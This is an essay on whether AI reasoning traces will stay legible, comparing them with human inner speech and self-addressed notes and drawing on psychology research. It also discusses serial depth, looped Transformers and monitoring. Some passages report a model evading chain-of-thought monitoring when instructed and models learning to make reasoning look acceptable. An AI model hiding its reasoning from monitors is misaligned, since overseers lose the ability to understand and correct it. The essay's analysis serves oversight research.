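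Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different branches inside. His example is two men, one with normal colour vision and one who cannot tell red from green. Other people reward both men for saying "red" when looking at something red, and discourage it otherwise. Both learn to use the word fairly well, but the colour-blind man relies on clues such as intensity, shape and setting, so he calls a lobster red only when it is boiled.

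If the bushes are a good analogy for language, people can understand each other despite private differences. Kemp (2017), in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony*, explains that how a speaker's nerves are arranged should not matter for translation, and that people ought to be able to translate a porpoise's squeaks if they amount to a language. An AI model's internal workings are very unlike a person's, but readers could ignore that as long as it used words the way people do.

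Quine's bushes also suggest why a model might stop doing so, since they match only because someone trims them. "Uniformity comes where it matters socially," Quine wrote, and he used the word "square" as an example. A square tile casts a lopsided image on the eye from most angles, so a learner would find it simpler to say "square" only when that image is square. But people standing in different places all use the word for the tile, so the learner adopts their more complicated rule. If nobody corrects the wording of a trace, the model could keep the simpler private rule.

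Trimming explains only part of why humans agree. According to Kemp, Quine later used evolution to explain why people respond alike despite their different nerves. People have similar needs, live in a shared environment and have evolved to notice the same things, such as a rabbit coming into view rather than a random piece of sky. Quine called this a pre-established harmony. A language model did not evolve alongside its readers. Its early training gives it much of their vocabulary, but if its usage starts to change, it has no shared perceptions to bring that usage back in line with theirs.

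### Drift without invention

The argument from calculus and Lojban depends on the assumption that a new language would have to be worth inventing. One commenter pointed out that even human languages drift rather than suddenly splitting off and competing with their predecessors. If traces change in the same way, nobody would have to choose a new language, so it doesn't matter that no mathematician ever needed one.

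In the 2025 post, 1a3orn distinguished "natural drift" from a "new better language". A better language would spread because it helped the model solve problems, while drift would be closer to a random walk. If drift were the whole explanation, rewarding a model for returning to ordinary language should not reduce its performance. But DeepSeek found that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language made it perform slightly worse.

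That result suggests that the mixed language was somewhat useful, which counts against the view that models gain nothing by leaving ordinary English. 1a3orn later offered another explanation. If a model had copied a human problem-solver's shorthand word for word, a reward for standard language would still suppress it, and performance could fall even though the model hadn't invented the shorthand.

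1a3orn is doubtful about drift partly because models first train on varied human text. 1a3orn also accepts that future readability probably depends on midtraining, a stage between initial training and reinforcement learning in which developers can train a model on selected examples of reasoning. Developers probably alternate midtraining and reinforcement learning several times, which gives them repeated chances to correct a model's language, as an audience corrects a human speaker's in Quine's account.

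The commenter who appears to be Schoen largely agrees that developers could do this. They expect meanings to drift if developers do nothing, and think there are probably easy remedies that would not greatly reduce performance, but doubt that AI companies will be disciplined enough to use them. It is unclear whether remedies that make traces easier to read would also make them less honest.

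## The view that human cases tell us little about models

Both forecasts assume that a reasoning trace does roughly the same job for a model as inner speech or private notes do for a person. If it doesn't, the children Vygotsky studied and the founders of calculus are weak evidence about how traces will develop.

### Thinking without language

People may not think in language at all, which is one reason to doubt the comparison. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews about two decades of brain research and concludes that people mainly use language to pass on thoughts they formed by other means.

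Some of their evidence comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. Researchers checked that these people had lost vocabulary and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear clearly. Conversely, some people with brain damage or genetic disorders reason poorly although their language is close to normal.

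Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by finding which parts of the brain respond more to language than to a similar task without it. They then scan the person doing mathematics, solving logic problems or reading computer code. The language areas show almost no activity during these tasks, while other networks become active.

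If this is right, inner speech is more like a commentary on thinking than the thinking itself. Someone who shortens a silent sentence to one word would lose little, because the thought is stored elsewhere in the brain. Inner speech would then be a poor guide to text that has to contain the reasoning.

The conclusion is disputed. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts, and objects that the three researchers never define "language", "thought" or "communication". But Watumull uses "language" for an abstract mental operation that combines elements into sets, and thinking could depend on that operation without resembling a written trace. Drijvers, Small and Skipper challenge the scan evidence more directly, arguing that language is widely distributed across the brain. If so, low activity in the "language areas" does not prove that a person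 is thinking without language.

Another paper, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, links language loss to poorer reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some cases like this, because damage to the language areas often extends to neighbouring systems. People who reason well after losing language provide stronger evidence, since they show that the reasoning they can still do doesn't require language. Language might still help, and people differ in how much they report thinking in words.

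The best reply is that the comparison does not require thought to consist of words. In Vygotsky's example of the barefoot boy, the thinker grasps the whole scene before finding any words for it. His theory is about how speech changes when there is no listener. Experts' notes also fit the comparison better than inner speech does. Most people could not multiply two six-digit numbers without writing down digits, so part of the reasoning happens on paper, as it does in a model's trace.

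The research on communication raises a different problem for the hopeful forecast. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that the need to be understood has shaped language. Common words tend to be short, and ambiguity lets speakers leave out what listeners already know. Languages also keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between grammatically linked words add up to 13, compared with 22 under one word order that languages rarely use.

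A model learns these features from human writing, but rewarding it for correct answers does not specifically preserve them. A Transformer can also attend directly to any earlier word in its input, so keeping related words close together may help it less than it helps a human listener.

### Why long reasoning has to be written down

A person can think about a problem for an hour without writing anything, but a Transformer can't carry out an equally long chain of reasoning in one run, for the reason Korbak and colleagues give.

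Suppose a model has three layers, and a problem takes seven steps, each of which needs one layer and the result of the previous step. The model can complete the first three steps while producing one token. When it produces the next token, each layer can use internal results from earlier tokens, but only those from the layers below it. The result of step three is in the top layer, so the model has to write it down and read it back in at the bottom layer to use it in step four. The model then completes steps four to six while producing the second token, writes down the result of step six, and completes step seven while producing the third token.

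*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can complete without passing through something interpretable, such as a written token. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine that adds pairs at the same time needs only three rounds, so the depth is 3.

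For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculated that the depth is at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. With 32,768 tokens, the limit is 4,490, and doubling the length adds only eight operations. Over a trace of 1,000 tokens, the model could therefore perform up to about 4.5 million operations in sequence, but no more than 4,490 of them without passing a result through a token.

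This differs from inner speech, but only on problems that need enough steps. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning because of what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, rather than a necessity, so the trace could be commentary the model doesn't need. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms would require long reasoning.

### What recurrent depth changes

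At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* raised the possibility that this limit was weakening by reporting that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its new model, Astra. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs its input through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka, who writes about model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses a stack of 22 layers twice to get the depth of 44 layers while storing only 22.

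The news alarmed many safety researchers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*). Several others worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

1a3orn replied that a model with 50 layers looped four times has no more serial depth than an ordinary model with 200 layers. Neither model puts the work inside its layers into words, so it makes little sense to say that only the looped one reasons in "neuralese". On this view, whether looped models refute the argument that long reasoning must pass through text depends on how many loops they use.

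OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Hashim reports him saying that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. In the three-layer example, the original model has to write down at least 23 intermediate results to solve a problem with 70 dependent steps. If it runs its layers twice per token, it has to write down at least 11, so a reader sees fewer of the steps. It would need 24 loops per token to solve the problem without writing any down.

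1a3orn accepts that monitoring could suffer if developers keep adding loops, or if reinforcement learning affects looped models unexpectedly. Redwood Research adds that even doubling a model's depth is substantial, because at the usual pace that would take years. More radical designs would remove the written step by feeding the model's internal state straight back into it. The hidden chain could then grow with every step, and the argument from written tokens would no longer apply.

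Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models, but the reason is unclear. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, blames the models' growing intelligence rather than changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) attributes the decline in monitorability partly to models becoming much more capable without any written reasoning. Models could improve in this way by being deeper or by making better use of the same depth, so this explanation does not settle the disagreement.

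One OpenAI finding fits the idea that hard reasoning still has to be done in text. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to, but OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion might largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Greater depth would also make the human comparison more apt, but this is not reassuring. The more a model can work out between tokens, the more its trace resembles notes on a phone, which remind the writer of thoughts mostly stored elsewhere.

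### How reward can reinforce a useless word

Inner speech grows out of conversation and continues alongside it. Someone who mutters in fragments on the way to work still has to make sense to colleagues. A model's reasoning trace instead develops under training that rewards results, which can reinforce words that contribute nothing to them.

1a3orn attributes such words to training, which reinforces a successful attempt as a whole. Suppose a model solves a problem in four of eight attempts. In three of the correct attempts and one of the incorrect ones, it happens to write "lantern lantern" after a useful step.

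A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, so the average is 0.5. One common method compares each attempt with the average of its group. Each correct attempt is 0.5 above average, so training makes its words more likely, and each incorrect one is 0.5 below, so training makes its words less likely. "Lantern lantern" appears in three correct attempts and one incorrect one, so its total is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1. The next time the model takes the useful step, it is a little more likely to add the phrase. If the step leads to a correct answer again, training reinforces the phrase along with the step.

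This takes some luck, because if the phrase has no effect, attempts without it should succeed just as often, and the rewards should roughly cancel out over many samples. But a lucky run can establish the habit, and a reward for correctness then puts no particular pressure on the model to drop it. A length penalty does, though only weakly for short phrases. At 0.0001 points per token, two wasted tokens reduce the reward by 0.0002 points and a thousand reduce it by 0.1, so the penalty should do more to remove long stretches of babble than an occasional stray word.

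Meta's CWM, a model for writing code, provides some evidence for this. A comment under 1a3orn's post quotes Meta's report that gibberish usually lowered rewards and became rarer early in training, but could increase later when training reinforced successful attempts that contained it. This doesn't show that the gibberish was useless, however.

People pick up habits in a similar way. 1a3orn compares the process to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. The athlete can at least ask whether the socks matter, but training has no similar step for questioning "lantern lantern". Neither the socks nor the phrase has a hidden meaning for an outsider to recover.

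Models also write for people, so the contrast with conversation is not complete. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model's answers to please readers can also change its traces, because the model typically uses many of the same parameters to write both. Pachocki notes that reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise. This may keep the language of a model's reasoning closer to the language it uses with people. But it's a poor substitute for a listener who asks what a word means, and the model may also learn to make its reasoning look acceptable.

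### Words that change the writer's state

1a3orn suggests that some odd text could help a model abandon an unproductive line of thought, even if the text has no meaning. A person who is stuck on a problem might go for a walk. A model can't stop producing tokens, and what it has just written strongly influences what it writes next. A few hundred tokens of filler might weaken the influence of its old approach enough for it to try a new one.

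In one trace that 1a3orn quotes, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times. It then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and returns to the question. If such breakdowns sometimes lead to a better approach, training will reinforce them along with whatever follows. If this explanation is right, the filler should come in long blocks, and models that can use tools should produce less of it, since they have other ways to break a repetitive pattern. Tests that remove the odd text can help distinguish this explanation from the accidental habits described above.

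Adele Lopez, who chants "math math math" in her head to start thinking about mathematics, suggested that models may also associate certain tokens with certain forms of thinking and learn to use those tokens to start them. Another commenter under 1a3orn's post described doing the same with the phrase "f is a function mapping from A to B". A third described chanting silently during an argument, then realising that thinking about something else would be an easier way to stop caring about the argument.

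A fourth commenter doubted that the last story had much to do with language models, because people tend to describe their minds in terms of recent technology. That is a fair warning about all these anecdotes, which show that a person can use words to direct attention, but not that models do the same.

Alternatively, the model may benefit from the extra runs, with the words hardly mattering. Jozdien, who was preparing a paper on illegible traces, suggested under 1a3orn's post that odd words might help by triggering further runs in which the actual reasoning takes place. If the argument about depth is right, this benefit is limited, because a word that the model repeats regardless of its progress carries almost no new result back to the bottom layer. The extra runs could help with work that the model can do in parallel, but they couldn't extend a long chain of dependent steps.

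If any of these explanations is correct, a reader who can't translate the repeated words hasn't necessarily missed part of the reasoning. The words may still be informative, since a monitor might learn that a certain phrase tends to come before a change of plan. 1a3orn also thinks that a word's role could change: it could begin as an accident, survive because it helps to clear the context, and later become part of the reasoning.

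### A vocabulary learned from people

Despite these differences, a model is first trained on human writing, which probably includes notes people wrote for themselves. An abbreviation in a reasoning trace might therefore be a copy of human shorthand rather than a sign that models and people develop shorthand in the same way.

Redwood Research discusses two conditions for treating a model's intermediate text as interpretable, building on the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues:

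- Developers have directly trained the model to make that text imitate human writing or look good to people.
- Any other training incentives are relatively weak. Incentives that work against ordinary language are worse than those that are merely unrelated to it.

Reasoning traces meet the first condition, because they begin as imitations of human text. Whether they meet the second is less certain. A reward for correct answers is mostly unrelated to ordinary language, while a strong length penalty discourages full sentences. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought that reasoning training had so far shaped traces less than the initial training on human text had. They warned that this could change if developers significantly scaled up reasoning training.

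A person's inner speech also meets the first condition, at least on Vygotsky's account, since children learn to talk with other people before they talk silently to themselves. This makes the human cases more relevant than the differences between brains and model layers might suggest. But people keep talking to others throughout their lives, whereas a model goes back to human text only if its developers arrange it.

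Redwood Research applies the second condition very loosely in its measure of depth. It rules out new symbols that have no human meaning, and text that developers have turned into a code for the model's internal state. But it allows any amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, even with length penalties that make the trace illegible. A model that meets this standard has a vocabulary that came from human language, but people may not be able to read what it writes. A stricter test from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the text.

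The link to human writing can also be indirect. Redwood Research counts a model's text as rooted in natural language even if the model learned partly from another model's garbled traces. One commenter thought o3's odd words might have reached later models this way.

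## How condensed human inner speech is when it is measured

The comparison with inner speech assumes that people talk to themselves in fragments. Vygotsky inferred this from children, and Ericsson and Simon (*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, 1998) remark that, as far as they know, he never tried to elicit and study inner speech in adults. Psychologists have since given adults questionnaires, interrupted them with beepers, timed them and recorded their brain activity. On the whole, adults report more full sentences than Vygotsky's account suggests. But few of these measurements come from people working on hard problems, where a model's reasoning trace matters most.

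### From full sentences to bare meaning

Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, proposed that inner speech takes two forms. Expanded inner speech keeps the sound and turn-taking of a conversation. Someone might silently ask "Should I ring the doctor today?" and answer "No, wait for the results." In condensed inner speech, the changes Vygotsky described have reached their limit, and the same person might think only "results", or have the meaning with hardly any words. According to *Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), Fernyhough treats the condensed form as the default and thinks stress and mental challenge push people towards the expanded one.

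If Fernyhough's proposal is right, people and the model in Anthropic's card-puzzle example respond to difficulty in opposite ways. But Vygotsky found that children's private speech was most condensed when they were using it to solve a problem.

The evidence that difficulty expands inner speech is indirect. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, people heard a conversation between a fast talker and a slow talker, then silently read passages that the two had supposedly written. They read the fast talker's passages faster than the slow talker's, but only when the passages were difficult. Difficulty seems to have made readers imagine the writer's voice, but they were reading printed sentences, so the result does not show that difficulty would make them put their own thoughts into fuller sentences.

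In a second, more relevant experiment, people switched between ways of judging what they saw, with a cue telling them which to use. When they had to keep repeating something irrelevant, which blocks inner speech, they switched more slowly if the cue was a single letter such as "S" but not if it was the whole word "SHAPE". The researchers concluded that people had been using inner speech to expand the abbreviation.

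In *The ConDialInt Model*, Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019) account for condensation by treating inner speech as ordinary speech production that the brain cuts short. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend that the bus is late. The speaker first settles what to convey, which gives a message without words. The speaker then finds the words, the grammar and a plan for the sound of "The bus is late," a stage called formulation. Finally, the brain works out the commands for the lips, tongue and larynx.

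The brain can stop this process at several points. If it stops before formulation, only the wordless message remains, and inner speech is highly condensed. If it stops before planning the movements, the person has the words and a plan for their sound but does not hear them, which Grandchamp and colleagues call a semi-expanded form. If it blocks only the final commands to the muscles, it can still predict how the sentence would have sounded, and the person experiences an inner voice.

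Condensation in this sense differs from shorthand like "L full → red R", because someone could have highly condensed inner speech without ever using an abbreviation. A thought that stops at the first stage has no words to decipher, and one that stops at the second may contain a complete sentence without sound.

Much of the laboratory evidence concerns how much of the sound of speech is missing from inner speech. When people recite tongue-twisters silently, they can report their own slips. The psychologists Oppenheim and Dell found that these slips tended to produce real words, so that "reef" became "leaf" more readily than "wreath" became "leath". People speaking aloud also tend to swap similar sounds, but the silent slips did not show this tendency. Oppenheim and Dell did find it in a later study when people mouthed the words, and Corley and colleagues found it in silent recitation. The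 amount of sound in inner speech may therefore depend on how close a person comes to moving their mouth. Because everyone recited set phrases, these experiments cannot show how many words people leave out when they think for themselves.

### What people report on questionnaires

Researchers have measured condensation, the omission of words from inner speech, mainly by asking people about it. McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough published the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire in 2011. Respondents rate 18 statements from "Certainly does not apply to me" to "Certainly applies to me", and five of the statements concern condensation. One compares verbal thinking to "shorthand notes". Another gives the example of thinking just "shops" for "I need to go to the shops". A third comes close to describing a human reasoning trace. It states that the respondent's thoughts would "read like a normal grammatical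 sentence" if written down, and agreeing with it counts against condensation.

Among the first university students to complete the questionnaire, 36.1% of responses indicated at least some condensed inner speech, compared with 77.2% for inner speech in the form of a dialogue. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report similar figures for a third group of students.

Alderson-Day, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018), in *The varieties of inner speech questionnaire*, revised the scale so that people rated how often they had each experience. They tested it on 1,472 readers, recruited largely through the *Guardian* website and the Edinburgh International Book Festival, and then on 377 people from universities. The university group's answers were as follows.

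| Kind of inner speech | Never to rarely | Sometimes | Often to all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Dialogue | 29% | 25% | 47% |

Readers who reported more dialogue tended to report slightly less condensation (a correlation of −0.23). This fits Fernyhough's scale, which places conversation at the expanded end. But nothing in these figures suggests that the condensed form is the default, as Fernyhough holds. Either he is wrong, or people don't notice their most condensed speech and remember only the sentences.

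### What people report when a beeper interrupts them

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has spent decades trying to get around the problem of memory. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, people carry a beeper that goes off at random during their normal day, and they note what they were experiencing in the last moment before each beep. After about six beeps, and within 24 hours, they go through each moment with interviewers, who press them on what they mean by phrases such as "saying to myself". Most people are poor at this at first, so they typically repeat the process on three to eight more days.

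The best estimate of how often people talk to themselves silently comes from 30 students, chosen to represent a larger group of 407. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) reports that these students were doing so in 26% of the sampled moments. Individual rates ranged from 0 to 75%, and five of the 30 had no inner speech in any of their roughly ten samples. A woman in another group was talking to herself in 17 of her 18 sampled moments.

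In this inner speaking, people generally used their own voice, with its usual rhythm and tone, and spoke in complete sentences. One man, for example, silently said "I don't want to go" while working out what to tell a friend. Occasionally a word was missing, as in "I'd like a … with cream cheese", where the speaker left a gap of the right length for "bagel". Hurlburt and colleagues describe condensation as relatively uncommon and reject Vygotsky's claim that inner speech consists only of predicates.

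One of Hurlburt and colleagues' counterexamples to Vygotsky is weaker than they suggest. A woman driving past a restaurant she had never noticed said to herself "Thai food!", and they count this as a subject with its predicate left out. But in Vygotsky's sense, "Thai food!" is itself the predicate, like "B" at the tram stop. Still, five of the six typical cases they give are full sentences, which contradicts his claim that all inner speech is condensed in this way. They do not report what proportion of all their samples were condensed.

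In about 22% of their samples, the 30 students were thinking something definite without any words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. In one case, a woman was wondering whether her friend Julio would drive his car or his pickup truck. She was sure that this was her thought, but no word for Julio, car or truck was present. Grandchamp and colleagues cite theorists who regard such thoughts as the most condensed inner speech. On that definition, extremely condensed speech is nearly as common as the ordinary kind. The definition doesn't help the comparison with AI, because a thought without words has no counterpart in a written trace. Only thoughts with words in them can show whether people use clipped language.

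People also seem to differ a great deal in how much inner speech they have. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts those differences but argues that they don't show anyone lacks inner speech entirely.

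### Why the methods disagree

Questionnaires and beeper studies give very different impressions of how much people talk to themselves, and Hurlburt and colleagues blame the questionnaires. Someone who seldom uses inner speech, but always in fragments, could reasonably tick "Certainly applies to me" for an item about fragments, and so could someone who talks to themselves in fragments all day. A more basic problem is that nobody taught the respondents what words for inner experience mean. A parent can correct a child who calls a blue cup green, but can't observe the child's inner speech and so can't correct the child's description of it. On their first day with the beeper, people often say they were "talking to themselves" when they turn out to have been hearing a voice, noticing a colour or thinking without words.

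The beeper method has the opposite weakness, because its long interviews may teach people to describe their experience in the interviewers' terms, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note. For example, someone who learns from Hurlburt that wordless thought is common may start to find it in their own experience.

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, compared questionnaire answers with in-the-moment reports from the same 51 students. The students first completed the original questionnaire on their phones. Over the next two weeks, an app prompted them at two random times a day to rate shorter versions of the statements as they applied at that moment.

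Students rated every kind of inner speech lower when the app prompted them at random than they had on the questionnaire. The average rating fell from 3.0 to 2.5 for condensation and from 4.4 to 3.2 for dialogue, on a six-point scale where 3 means that the statement, if anything, slightly does not apply. But students who had described their inner speech as more condensed on the questionnaire also tended to give higher condensation ratings when prompted. The correlation was 0.69, the highest for any kind of inner speech, compared with 0.30 for dialogue and 0.03 for judging their own behaviour. So people may overestimate how condensed their inner speech is and still know roughly how they compare with others.

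The app's statement was "My thinking was shortened compared to my normal, out-loud speech." A student could disagree, and so give a low score, either because they were thinking in full sentences or because they were not thinking in words at all.

The methods give fairly similar results on condensation, which is a minority experience in both. Both also mostly sample everyday moments, such as doing one's hair, watching television or driving past restaurants. This limits the comparison with a reasoning trace, which records an attempt to solve a problem.

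### How fast inner speech runs

If inner speech leaves a lot out, it should express ideas faster than speech aloud. Korba (1990) estimated its speed at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute. People solved short verbal problems silently, then set out their reasoning in full. Korba compared the length of the full statement with the time taken to solve the problem silently. Someone who solved a problem in three seconds and then needed 200 words to explain it would have a rate of 4,000 words a minute.

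This assumes that all 200 words were present in some form during those three seconds. The solver might have thought partly in images, or worked out some of the steps only when asked for them. The figure measures how much longer an explanation takes than a thought. It doesn't show that inner speech is condensed unless the thought was inner speech.

Researchers who timed expanded inner speech found it almost no faster than speaking aloud. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and to time themselves. Silent sentences were slightly faster, which the researchers put down to the time it takes to move the mouth. Brock (2008) ran a similar experiment for a master's thesis, *The Rate of Inner Speech*, and found no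 average difference, though some people were faster silently and others aloud. Both experiments rely on participants pressing a key at the right moment, and nobody else can check the timing of a silent sentence.

Counting gives a somewhat better check, because the last number a person reaches shows how far they got. In the three experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* (2026), people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, with correlations above 0.85, and they got further silently in only one experiment. But people can't skip numbers when they count, and Netsell's study had participants produce full sentences, so these results show only that uncondensed inner speech runs at about the speed of talking.

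In one of Hurlburt's cases, a man slamming a book shut reported silently saying "What a jerk! I hope I never see that idiot again!" He experienced all eleven words at a normal pace, within the time it took the book to close. If that was half a second, he was speaking at 1,320 words a minute. The words may have been condensed in a way he could not detect, or he may have felt a flash of anger and supplied the sentence when he described it. If people routinely supply sentences this way, beeper studies will overstate how often inner speech comes in full sentences.

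### Whether people can expand a condensed thought

Anyone who hopes to read compressed reasoning needs to know whether the thinker can spell it out on request. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s by having people talk while they work. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of such talk. At Level 1, people say aloud the words already in their minds. At Level 2, they also put nonverbal thoughts, such as images, into words, but add nothing else. At Level 3, they describe or explain their thinking to someone.

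Thinking aloud consists of Levels 1 and 2, and it produces fragments. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 who says "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". A listener who didn't know the problem could make little of "fourteen", but one who knows it and learned the same method at school can reconstruct nearly everything. Six fours are 24, so the person carries the 2. Six twos are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and adding 144 gives 864.

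Researchers fill larger gaps in a protocol in a similar way. They work out the routes that a person with the participant's knowledge could have taken to a solution, then see which of these the fragments fit. Different analysts can agree closely, although Ericsson and Simon concede that the spoken record often omits much of the knowledge and processing behind a performance.

Think-aloud protocols are the best evidence that people are terse when they solve problems. Ericsson and Simon found that people who think aloud mostly produce incomplete sentences and rarely correct their slips, and they compare this speech with Vygotsky's description of inner speech. Their finding also counts against the idea that people return to full sentences when a problem is hard, at least in arithmetic. They take the spoken words to express the same thoughts that a person working silently would have, but they do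 not show that the silent person has the same words.

When people explain their thinking, at Level 3, they have to unpack complex thoughts, make their references clear and check that the listener can follow. Ericsson and Simon argue that people therefore choose more orderly methods that are easier to communicate, and that this changes the sequence of thoughts they were supposed to report.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the distinction in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke as they worked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining their thoughts improved it. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. Researchers still dispute whether thinking aloud is harmless in every task, especially recognising faces and solving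 puzzles that require sudden insight. Thinking aloud could also change how people think without changing their scores.

People can usually expand a condensed thought, but they do more thinking in the course of explaining it properly. The clear account an observer gets therefore describes a slightly different, and probably better, line of thought than the original fragments did.

### Reading inner speech from the brain

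Brain implants might eventually let researchers study inner speech without relying on people's reports of it. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. All four had lost most or all of their ability to speak through motor neurone disease (ALS) or a stroke. Imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity in the motor cortex as attempted speech, but the activity was weaker.

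Three of the four participants used a system that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14 and 33% of the words wrong across participants. With 125,000 words, the error rates for the two people who tried it ranged from 26 to 54%. The researchers supplied every sentence and asked the participants to imagine saying it. The results therefore show that a computer can read complete sentences when people deliberately produce them, but not that people think in complete sentences when left alone. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* also used set material, giving its two participants six real words and two invented ones.

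Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then reproduced the directions with a joystick. The researchers could decode the directions from the speech signals, presumably because the participant was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They could not decode anything from the same signals when there was only one arrow, or when the participant had to copy a drawing of lines. In another task, two people counted shapes of a particular kind in a grid, and a decoder that could output only numbers produced higher numbers as they counted.

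People did use silent words to get through these tasks, but lists of directions and numbers are already short and leave little to condense. Kunz and colleagues came closest to free thought when they asked people to think about things such as a favourite quotation from a film. The decoder detected more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but its output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish the wording because they could not tell whether it represented what the participants were thinking.

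The gibberish could have causes other than condensed inner speech. The participants may have been thinking partly in pictures, and the decoder was trained only on cued sentences. Such decoders also use a statistical model of English to choose between possible words, so they may turn a clipped thought into nonsense or into something closer to a normal sentence.

### What would settle the question

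Researchers lack a word-by-word record of inner speech as people silently solve problems of increasing difficulty in whatever way comes naturally. To get one from an implant, they would have to train the decoder on clipped notes as well as full sentences, and remove any preference for normal English. They could then count the words people use for each step. Vygotsky's account predicts fewer words as the problem takes more of the thinker's attention, while Fernyhough's predicts more. If Hurlburt is right, many steps will contain no words, and interviewing people after a beep could help distinguish those steps from ones where the decoder missed the words.

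Giving the transcripts to strangers, some with the problem and some without, would show how much of the reasoning they could recover. Current decoders are not accurate enough for this, because one that gets a quarter of the words wrong, in a sentence it was trained to expect, would make even fully worded inner speech look condensed.

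## How well people read messages that others wrote for themselves

Researchers can't yet transcribe inner speech, but they can ask people to write notes for their own use and then give the notes to strangers. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s. Most use shapes that have no ordinary names and ask readers to match each description to its shape.

### Notes for oneself and notes for a stranger

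*The effects of intended audience on message production and comprehension* (Fussell and Krauss, 1989) reports the central experiment. People described nonsense figures, some so that they could pick out the figures themselves later and others so that a stranger could. Descriptions for a stranger averaged 12.7 words, compared with 5.0 for descriptions for oneself. People then tried to match descriptions to figures.

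| Description | Figures correctly identified |
|---|---|
| The reader's own | 86% |
| A stranger's, written for someone else | 60% |
| A stranger's, written for the stranger's own use | 49% |

Guessing among the four figures would be right 25% of the time, so the readers clearly understood a good deal of what strangers had written. They did much worse than with their own descriptions, but private wording explains only part of the gap. Accuracy was 37 percentage points lower for strangers' private descriptions than for people's own, and it was still 26 points lower when the stranger had been writing for someone else. Writing for someone else took two and a half times as many words and raised accuracy by only 11 points.

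Even when working from their own descriptions, people misidentified 14% of the figures. A writer who has forgotten what prompted a note can misunderstand it.

Two decades earlier, Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer (1968) had studied the same question by asking people to name colours for themselves or for others. Their title used Vygotsky's terms "inner speech" and "external speech". People identified colours best from their own names, less well from names strangers had chosen for others, and worst from names strangers had chosen for themselves. Danks (1970) compared descriptions of novel figures written for communication with those written for memory. Figures are probably a harder test than colours, because people naming a colour for themselves can still use the many ordinary colour words.

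These private names differ somewhat from inner speech, because someone who writes a note for next week has to allow for forgetting, while a thinker already has the subject in mind. The experiments are therefore better evidence about notes people write to themselves than about silent thought. A model can usually still read the problem and its earlier reasoning when it uses an abbreviation, so it may be able to leave out more than a person writing a note for later.

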